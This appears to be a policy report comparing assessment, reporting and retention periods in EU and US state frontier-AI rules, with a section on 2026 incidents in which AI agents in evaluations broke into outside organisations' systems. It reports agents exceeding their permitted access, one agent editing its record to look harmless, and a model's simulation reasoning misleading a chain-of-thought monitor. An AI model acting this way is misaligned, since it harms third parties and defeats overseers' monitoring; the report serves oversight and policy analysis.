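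The Code's numbers can also go out of date. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. They wanted a schedule that providers could predict, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years, so emergency updates could be needed more often than the drafters expected. The Commission will review the AI Act itself less often, with the main reviews due in 2028 and 2029 and then every four years.

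The drafters also worried about rigidity, though in the compute threshold rather than the intervals. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only five to 15 companies, but noted estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, or giving companies a quick way to contest their classification.

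The number of companies also affects the intervals, because the AI Office has to read the reports. If 15 companies each had one top model, the office would receive up to 30 scheduled updates a year, and with 100 companies it would receive up to 200, or nearly one every working day. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also complained that its employees were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier.

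### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on frontier models since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

There is little public evidence so far of how the Commission has used these powers. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can see from the date whether a six-month update is late, but to show that a company missed a trigger, it has to argue that something "materially undermined" a safety case.

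The amending law also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot, with some exceptions. The Office can inspect companies, order them to keep any data it needs, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on those that don't cooperate. It has five years to act after an infringement ends, whereas companies may have to keep logs for only six months.

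A deployer could delete its logs before the AI Office has decided whether to act. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to take up the case, and the AI Office has up to four months to reply. If the authority asks three months after the event, the reply could come in month 7, when a deployer that keeps logs for the minimum period has already deleted them. The AI Office can prevent this by ordering the company to keep its data, but only if the order comes before the logs are deleted.

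## Assessment and monitoring periods in US state AI laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set no interval for reassessing a released model, but by default they require the largest developers to report every three months on the risks of using their models internally. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, schedules reassessments for models on the market and applies lighter checks to models that companies use only internally.

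All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Most of the periods apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a fair guide to which developers can afford the work, but not to how dangerous their models are. A company with revenue of $400 million could train a model as capable as a large developer's and would not need a safety framework.

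Each state's law applies to any developer whose models people there can use. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that effectively means every major frontier developer in the world.

### California's three-month default

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Each developer explains in its framework how it decides what counts as a substantial modification, so it controls which modifications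 require new summaries.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that it specifies in writing. These summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the California Legislature's analysis of late amendments.

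Three months is the default reporting period, but a developer can choose another without justifying it to anyone. If a developer tells the Office that it will report once a year, the Office has no legal power to refuse. Penalties can be sought only by the attorney general, who would have to persuade a court that a yearly schedule is unreasonable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

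New York's version differs by a few words. The developer can request another schedule, but the regulator has to agree to it, as the law firm Davis Polk also notes. Until the regulator agrees, the developer owes a summary every three months. Illinois uses most of California's wording but adds "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". A developer could argue that this requires the agency's agreement only for later updates to the schedule, but the more natural reading matches New York's. Even New York requires less evidence than the rule for carbon dioxide wells, which lists what an operator must supply before it can replace the 50-year default.

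New York's rule may also lead developers to report quarterly in California, since withholding a summary they already write for New York would save them little work.

A developer must send a summary of "any assessment". If it assessed its internal risks in January and not again, it could argue that it had nothing new to send in April. The three months are therefore closer to a reporting interval than a reassessment interval, and the developer decides in its framework how often to assess those risks.

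That choice becomes binding because SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. If the framework promises a new assessment every six months, a late assessment violates the law. A three-day delay, like the one Anthropic once admitted to, would probably bring little or no penalty. But the rule gives a developer's lawyers a reason to replace "every six months" with "regularly".

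### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly in numbers. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
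- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York and Illinois use the same definition. Losses in the value of shares do not count towards the $1 billion.

These numbers set the scope of the law, not a performance objective. An objective for a tail risk needs a probability and a period, such as "less than a one in 10,000 chance per year", and SB 53 has neither. Suppose one developer estimates its chance of causing such an incident at one in 10,000 a year, and another at one in 20 a year, which compounds to a 40% chance of at least one incident within ten years. Both comply if they publish their frameworks, follow them and describe the results honestly.

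The scope also has gaps that matter for tail risks. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material", so a developer could argue that a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster is too small. The single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model contributed to 100 separate attacks that each killed 40 people and did little property damage, none of them would meet the definition, even though 4,000 people would have died.

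A law without an objective has a reasonable defence. Tests before release cannot show that a failure this rare stays within a numerical limit, and SB 53's stated aim is greater transparency. Publishing frameworks at least lets outsiders compare them and criticise weak ones.

New York's original RAISE Act did contain something like an objective. It prohibited releasing a model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the National Law Review. The act did not quantify "unreasonable" either, and a court might have had to interpret the word only after a disaster. Still, the state could have acted against a developer that released a dangerous model while following all of its own rules. New York dropped the prohibition when it amended the act, and the other two laws do not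 contain one.

### New York's deadlines and records

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original provisions with text close to California's law, including the yearly framework review and the 30-day deadline for publishing changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' rules on frameworks and transparency reports identical.

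New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York's period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whereas California's starts at discovery. Suppose staff find strong signs on 1 March 2027 that a model has deceived them and disabled its monitoring, and they confirm it on 20 March. The report would be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois. In California it would be due by 16 March, or by 4 April if the developer could persuade the state that it discovered the incident only when it was certain. All three states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

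Many alarming events would not trigger any of these deadlines. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A third category covers harm on the catastrophic scale. The fourth is the only one that can apply before harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's Code, by contrast, sets a separate deadline for stolen weights. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody could fall outside the state definitions (see "How long the AI agent breaches of 2026 went unnoticed").

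The amendment also shortened the retention period. Under the original act, developers had to keep unredacted copies of their safety protocols while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. The current text requires them to keep whatever they redact from published documents for five years, as California's law does. If a developer publishes a redacted framework in March 2027 for a model that customers use until 2034, it would have had to keep the full version until 2039 under the original rule. The current rule apparently lets the developer delete it in 2032, while the model is still in use.

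None of the three states requires developers to keep logs of what their models did, even for the six months that EU law sets for high-risk systems.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement in New York and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information materially changes. This combines a calendar interval with triggers, as Anthropic's framework once did for model tests, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state office that administers the act could set more useful periods later, because it can adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements.

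### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start a year later. New York's bill also originally required auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. One version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to allow time for what the California Assembly's analysis called a "nascent industry" of auditors to grow.

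The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need its first auditor from about the start of April. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, a retention rule that New York dropped.

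The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor is not required to judge whether the models are safe. A developer that carefully follows a weak framework should therefore get a good report.

A yearly interval seems adequate for that limited purpose. Time horizons would grow eightfold between audits if they kept doubling every four months, but a company's procedures change more slowly than its models. The greater weakness is that an audit examines past conduct. If a developer skips a safety test in February and an auditor discovers this in December, the finding can embarrass the company and perhaps expose it to a penalty, but the model may already have been in use for ten months.

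If "annually" means once in each calendar year, a developer could hire one auditor in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, almost two years apart. Yearly framework reviews could be just as far apart. The EU's Code avoids this by requiring a review at least every 12 months. Illinois also doesn't specify how long an audit may take. An 11-week audit, as long as METR's investigation of Anthropic, would take up about a fifth of the year.

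The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, but an auditor who wants the job again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Two California laws address this problem, both signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on the same day in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. SB 813, which became law on 9 September according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set the rules for selecting and regulating independent organisations that assess the risks of AI systems and models.

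Neither law appears to require developers to undergo assessments or to specify how often assessments should happen. A summary by GovBuddy (2026) mentions yearly reports from the verification organisations. But it says a commission runs the scheme, whereas *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* names the Government Operations Agency, so the yearly reports may come from an earlier draft of the law. The two laws could make assessments more trustworthy without making them more frequent.

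### The periods side by side

The table shows which of the five kinds of period each law sets. "Case-specific" means the period depends on the particular developer or model, and "mixed" means the period combines a fixed number with something case-specific.

| Kind of period | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | None | None | None |
| Test | None | None | None |
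| Monitoring | None | None | None |
| Reassessment: framework | Yearly review (fixed) | Yearly review (fixed) | Yearly review and yearly audit (fixed) |
| Reassessment: internal use | Summary every 3 months, or as the developer specifies (mixed) | Summary every 3 months, or as the regulator agrees (mixed) | Summary every 3 months, or apparently as the regulator agrees (mixed) |
| Reassessment: released models | On a new or substantially modified model (case-specific) | Same (case-specific) | Same (case-specific) |
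| Retention | 5 years for redacted material (fixed) | 5 years for redacted material (fixed) | 5 years for redacted material (fixed); deployment plus 5 years for audit reports (mixed) |

No state sets a modelling, test or monitoring period. A developer could release a new model after two days of assessment if its framework allowed this and it published the summaries. By contrast, the EU's Code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations. State laws require developers to report critical incidents they discover, with no end date, but leave each developer to describe in its framework how it will look for them.

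A released model that its developer never substantially modifies therefore needs no further assessment, however many people use it or learn to misuse it. Even a critical safety incident does not require a new assessment, whereas a serious incident can require one under the EU's Code. The developer reports the incident to the state, but its own framework determines whether it also reassesses the model. A legislature could close this gap with one sentence, without setting a fixed period between assessments.

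From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them. This review is more frequent than the two-year review suggested for the EU's safety chapter, but the department cannot make the changes itself.

### Federal pre-emption

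A federal law could override all of these periods, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Before New York enacted the RAISE Act, the White House issued an executive order that aimed to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order does not by itself repeal any state law. Skadden notes that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration.

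New York had not postponed its law by 10 November, when Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) showed one section of the act unchanged since April and due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Regulators in California and New York may also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if it is at least roughly as strict. In Illinois, a federal rule can substitute for the whole act, so it must also require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal law covering only incident reports would leave the yearly audits in place unless Congress also pre-empted them.

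## How long the AI agent breaches of 2026 went unnoticed

The EU and state deadlines for reporting an incident don't limit how long it can go unnoticed beforehand. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) got into outside organisations' systems without permission, or tried to. The developers and testers took between three days and more than six months to notice.

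Each case has three dates: when the breach happened, when the developer noticed it, and when the public heard about it. How quickly the developer noticed depended mostly on its monitoring. How soon the public heard after that depended on how long the developer investigated and how willing it was to disclose the breach. All the breaches with known dates happened during testing or internal use, so a monitoring period that started at a model's release would not have covered them.

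### What happened and when

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the breach began on 10 July, and by 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face had already reported, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system earlier that week.

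When OpenAI noticed is debatable. In late May, one of its internal teams saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. OpenAI took about seven weeks from the team's observation to respond fully, and it accepts that some early signals should have prompted it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals. A longer monitoring period would not have helped, because someone had already seen the behaviour.

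OpenAI found its next case when it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 June in the US (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal agent researching medical spending had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

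OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. The government announced the breach on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

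The Hugging Face incident also prompted Anthropic to check its own models. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. Claude's prompts had described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the tests connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

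That review missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for METR to examine. It published the case on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed its own case much faster. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including trying to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an alert on 28 July about data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and AISI published its findings on 4 August.

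Two other cases lack a date for when the developer noticed. In September, Google confirmed an incident from a May test of its Gemini model. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a group of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees acknowledged they had known for weeks.

| Case | Happened | Noticed | Made public | Delay before noticing | Delay before publication |
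|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 July | 21 July | 9 days | 2 days |
| OpenAI and Medicare (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Up to 54 days | At least 43 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | 9 September | 182 to 242 days | 9 to 39 days |
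| AISI | From 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | 3 days | 7 days |
| Google Gemini | May | | September | | |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | | September | | |

In most of the cases with full dates, the developer took much longer to notice the breach than to publish it. AISI is an exception, since it noticed after three days and published a week later. In the Medicare case, the two delays may have been similar, because OpenAI waited at least 29 days before telling the agency. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, though a regulator might not have classed this one as serious, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

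### Two weeks, three months and six months

The next table shows whether the developer or tester, with the methods it actually used, noticed each breach before a monitoring window of each length would have closed, had it opened on the day of the breach.

| Case | Two weeks | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI and Medicare | No | Yes | Yes |
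| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | No | Only if it happened after about 23 April | Yes |
| Anthropic, fourth | No | No | No |
| AISI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The longer windows do better, but their length mattered less than whether anyone was watching. Each Claude run in the four Anthropic incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so someone watching live could have stopped it within a day or two. Nobody was, and once Anthropic did look, it found three incidents in about a day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only two days to get from the first breach to administrator-level access. A team that reviewed its records every two weeks could easily have met a two-week deadline for noticing this attack and still found it only after the damage was done.

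How long a breach goes unnoticed also depends on how much of the record someone reads. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, in some cases live, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. The reviewer would then have had to recognise the problem.

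Anthropic could look back only because it had kept its transcripts. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies to high-risk systems and would not have covered these tests, but it is a useful benchmark. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after exactly six months, it would have lost the record of the January incident by the end of July, before it found the incident. It would still have had the April records when its review began, but those would have expired during October. In September, Anthropic announced that METR had agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. Even if METR had started that day, the April records would have been deleted before the eight weeks ended. A retention period therefore has to cover the investigation as well as the delay before anyone notices an incident.

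### The cases nobody has found

These figures include only detected breaches, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. Suppose two breaches happen every month, and the developer notices one after a month and the other after a year. After ten months, the record will include only the quick discoveries, so the average delay will appear to be one month when it is actually six and a half. The early follow-up of boys treated with Skysona missed the cancers that took longer to appear in the same way.

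The delays in the table also shrink through the year, from at least six months for January's breach to three days for one in late July. This pattern would appear even if monitoring had not improved, because the developers and testers noticed all five cases between 19 July and the end of August. A breach on 25 July could not have gone unnoticed for six months by then.

The discoveries were also linked. The attack on Hugging Face prompted both the OpenAI review that found the Medicare breach and the Anthropic review that found the first three Claude incidents. The January incident came to light only because METR was going to examine those three. If the attack on Hugging Face had failed, Anthropic and OpenAI might still not know about the others. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would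 ever have caught its incidents. Anthropic calls its review proactive, which is fair in that nobody forced it to look, but it did so only after OpenAI's disclosure.

Anthropic's later search gives a rough indication of how many serious cases it may still be missing. After finding the January incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking one catch and counting how many of the next catch are marked. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m of the second catch are marked, the estimated total is

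n₁ × n₂ / m

The first review found three incidents and the later one found four, including those three, so the estimate is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none were missed. However, the method assumes that the two searches are independent, whereas both used AI to look for similar signs, and Anthropic already knew of all four incidents when it ran the second. Both searches could have missed a breach that looked quite different, but the result is still reassuring about breaches like the known ones.

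OpenAI's list is less complete. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used a small number of accounts on other public services without permission, but did not say when. Independent researchers later identified at least 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

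The five dated cases show that a breach can go unnoticed for more than six months, but they are far too few to show what is typical. Two of the five were noticed in less than two weeks. Even if the five were a random sample of all breaches, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval for the share noticed that quickly would run from about 5% to 85%.

None of the breaches was a catastrophe. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach relatively minor. People would probably notice a catastrophe much faster, since its victims would be hard to miss. But for tail risks, a developer needs to notice the breach before it causes harm, and these cases suggest that a quiet breach can go unnoticed for months. The delay could be longer if a model tried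 to hide its actions. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four incidents, but one agent in AISI's test edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

### Changes to monitoring

Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while working. The monitors had covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of Astra, its most capable, it requires them for all other tool use too.

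The monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about when employees must escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop a run. These rules address what went wrong in May more directly than the monitors do.

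OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would probably have been enough time to stop them. But OpenAI had used lessons from this incident to improve its monitoring, so the result probably overstates how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar incident.

Anthropic built a classifier that monitors its tests in real time. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in its riskier training environments, and has extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor their runs continuously.

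When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The after-the-fact monitors, which rely on the model's chain of thought, missed the incident that worried the company most. Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and that reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. This is a serious weakness, because OpenAI's new requirements also rely on reading a model's reasoning. Alerts from ordinary security monitoring of the agents' network activity led to the two fastest discoveries, at OpenAI on 19 July and at AISI on 28 July.

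AISI is adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, and its staff must now justify giving agents internet access. It is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which may reveal older cases with longer delays if the records still exist. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said in its August account of these changes how long it will keep its transcripts.

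## Arguments for fixed and for case-specific periods in AI rules

Most AI rules now combine a few fixed numbers with wide discretion for the developer, and lawmakers could shift that balance either way. No published work appears to frame the question for AI as a choice between fixed and case-specific periods. Legal scholars have debated whether laws in general should be precise or open-ended, and AI researchers have debated risk thresholds, monitoring methods and how detailed regulation should be. Applying their arguments to the length of an assessment period is an inference.

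### What a fixed period saves

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of rules and standards. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. Courts settle the precise meaning of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, when they judge what someone did. Kaplow argued that rules typically cost more to write, while standards typically cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. A 60-day test period for every frontier model is a rule, while a duty to test each model for as long as its hazard requires is closer to a standard.

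The number of cases therefore matters. In an invented example, a legislature spends $10 million on research to choose one period for all models, while working out a separate period costs $1 million per model. The single period becomes cheaper after ten models. If ten developers each release two models a year, they reach that number in six months. But the saving disappears if the technology changes so fast that the legislature has to redo the research more than twice a year. No legislature would do that, so the practical danger is that an outdated period stays in force. This danger is greater for AI than for carbon dioxide storage, because carbon dioxide behaves underground as it did when EPA wrote its 50-year default, while the length of tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling every few months.

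These sums leave out the harm from applying the wrong period. A single period will be too long for some models and too short for others. Kaplow also discusses this problem, but separates it from the question of when the law's content is decided, because lawmakers can write a detailed rule as well as a simple one. The FDA, for example, sets follow-up periods for gene therapy in advance and varies them by type of product. A graded period can therefore fit the hazard better, and companies can still know beforehand what they must do.

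Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans. This is the main argument for predictability, and it doesn't rule out case-specific periods. ADM, for example, knew from its permit that it would have to monitor its well for ten years. But it didn't know this before it applied, and an AI developer planning a release for next month has less time to negotiate a period than a company planning a well.

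The clearest advantage of fixed periods is that they are easier to enforce. An official needs only two dates to check that a developer waited 60 days. To check a case-specific period, the official has to judge the developer's risk analysis, and the developer knows far more about the model. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US government's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic. A regulator with that budget would probably have to accept most of the analyses it received.

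But a fixed period is easy to enforce partly because the official checks only how much time passed between two dates. A developer could run weak tests for 60 days and still comply. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules can lead to this kind of box-ticking.

A common period also makes results comparable, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lets companies report percentages that can't be compared because they don't have to state a period. But comparisons only need a shared reporting period, and the assessment can continue beyond it. For example, a regulator could ask everyone to report the risk for the first year and also for as long as people are likely to use the model.

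Without a fixed number, a developer can also choose assumptions that suit it, or avoid making a checkable promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 0% for evaluation frequency because its framework specified neither a time interval nor an increase in computing power. The company wrote only that it typically repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training. This is good evidence of what companies do when nobody makes them choose a number, but weaker evidence against case-specific rules in law, which can require companies to justify their choice. The US rule for carbon dioxide wells, for example, lets operators propose their own period but requires a long list of supporting evidence.

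### What a cut-off can hide

The best argument for basing the period on the hazard is that a fixed period can leave out the worst outcome. A developer might withdraw one model after a year, while companies build another into their products and use it for ten. A legally required two-year risk estimate would cover the first model's whole life but only a fifth of the second's.

EPA defended its cut-off for Yucca Mountain on the grounds that distant estimates are too uncertain to decide a licence (see "Yucca Mountain and the move from 10,000 years to a million"). The same objection applies to AI much sooner, because nobody can say what tools people will connect to a model in three years. But a developer can know that the hazard could still exist in year six without estimating the risk for that year. The NRC's staff used a similar shortcut for low-level waste, in which an operator first checks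 whether the site contains a significant amount of long-lived material. The equivalent check for AI would be whether the developer can still change or withdraw the model when the assessment period ends.

Uniform periods also impose costs on products that don't need them. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites estimates that quality requirements for nuclear plants add a premium of 23% for concrete and 41% for steel. These estimates show that safety rules can raise the price even of common materials, though not whether the extra quality was worth the money. Lawmakers can avoid much of this cost for AI by exempting weaker models, as the compute and revenue thresholds already do. The remaining difficulty is large models that turn out to be fairly safe, since nobody knows which ones those are before testing.

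### How performance standards have failed

A case-specific period usually goes with a performance objective, since the developer assesses the model for as long as the objective requires. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the supposed superiority of such objectives largely theoretical and describes four problems with them.

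One problem with flexible standards is fraud. Volkswagen evaded EPA's limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, which shows how hard it can be for an agency to measure what a company achieves. Companies may also meet the letter of a standard in whatever way is cheapest, like teachers who teach to the test. Regulators can also focus on one goal and miss others. The first US standard for child-resistant packaging produced bottles that adults struggled to open, so some people left them open and children could reach the pills. Early air bags passed tests with dummies the size of an average man but put children and smaller adults at greater risk. Flexible standards don't prevent conflict either, and businesses and environmental groups have often sued EPA over them.

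The air bag case is the closest to the problem of tail risks. Regulators set a measurable objective, companies met it, and the harm fell on people the test didn't represent. An AI rule that limited the chance of a catastrophe in the first year could fail in the same way, because a developer could comply while releasing a model whose harms come mostly in the third year. If the regulator let the developer choose the period, the developer could also comply by choosing one that excludes most of the harm.

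Volkswagen's fraud is also an argument against fixed test procedures, because it depended on a predictable laboratory test. If an AI rule specified the length and content of every test, a developer could more easily train for the test, or a model could more easily recognise it. A regulator could reduce this danger by fixing the minimum length and varying the content.

Coglianese does not recommend giving up performance standards. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), the longer article behind the essay, he asks regulators to examine how they would enforce each alternative. His cases are about what regulators measured, not how long they measured it, so they are not evidence that a fixed period works better. They do suggest that a regulator should accept a case-specific period only if it can check the analysis behind it.

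### Risk models for AI

The usual tool for such an analysis is probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a nuclear reactor's core, then estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) traces the method's rise to the Apollo space programme and proposes using it for AI, though it calls provable guarantees the most dependable kind.

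An invented example shows how the result could determine a reassessment interval. Suppose that a catastrophe through misuse requires four steps:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A capable group tries in a given year | 10% |
| The model gives it decisive help | 5% |
| The safeguards fail to stop it | 20% |
| The attack succeeds on a large scale | 10% |

The product is one in 10,000 a year. If a regulator wants the risk between assessments to stay below one in 1,000, the developer could wait ten years. But if each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction, and the interval could be anywhere from 45 days to about 800 years. The four errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction unless the analysts share a mistaken belief. Even so, the range is too wide to show whether three months or a year is the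 right interval.

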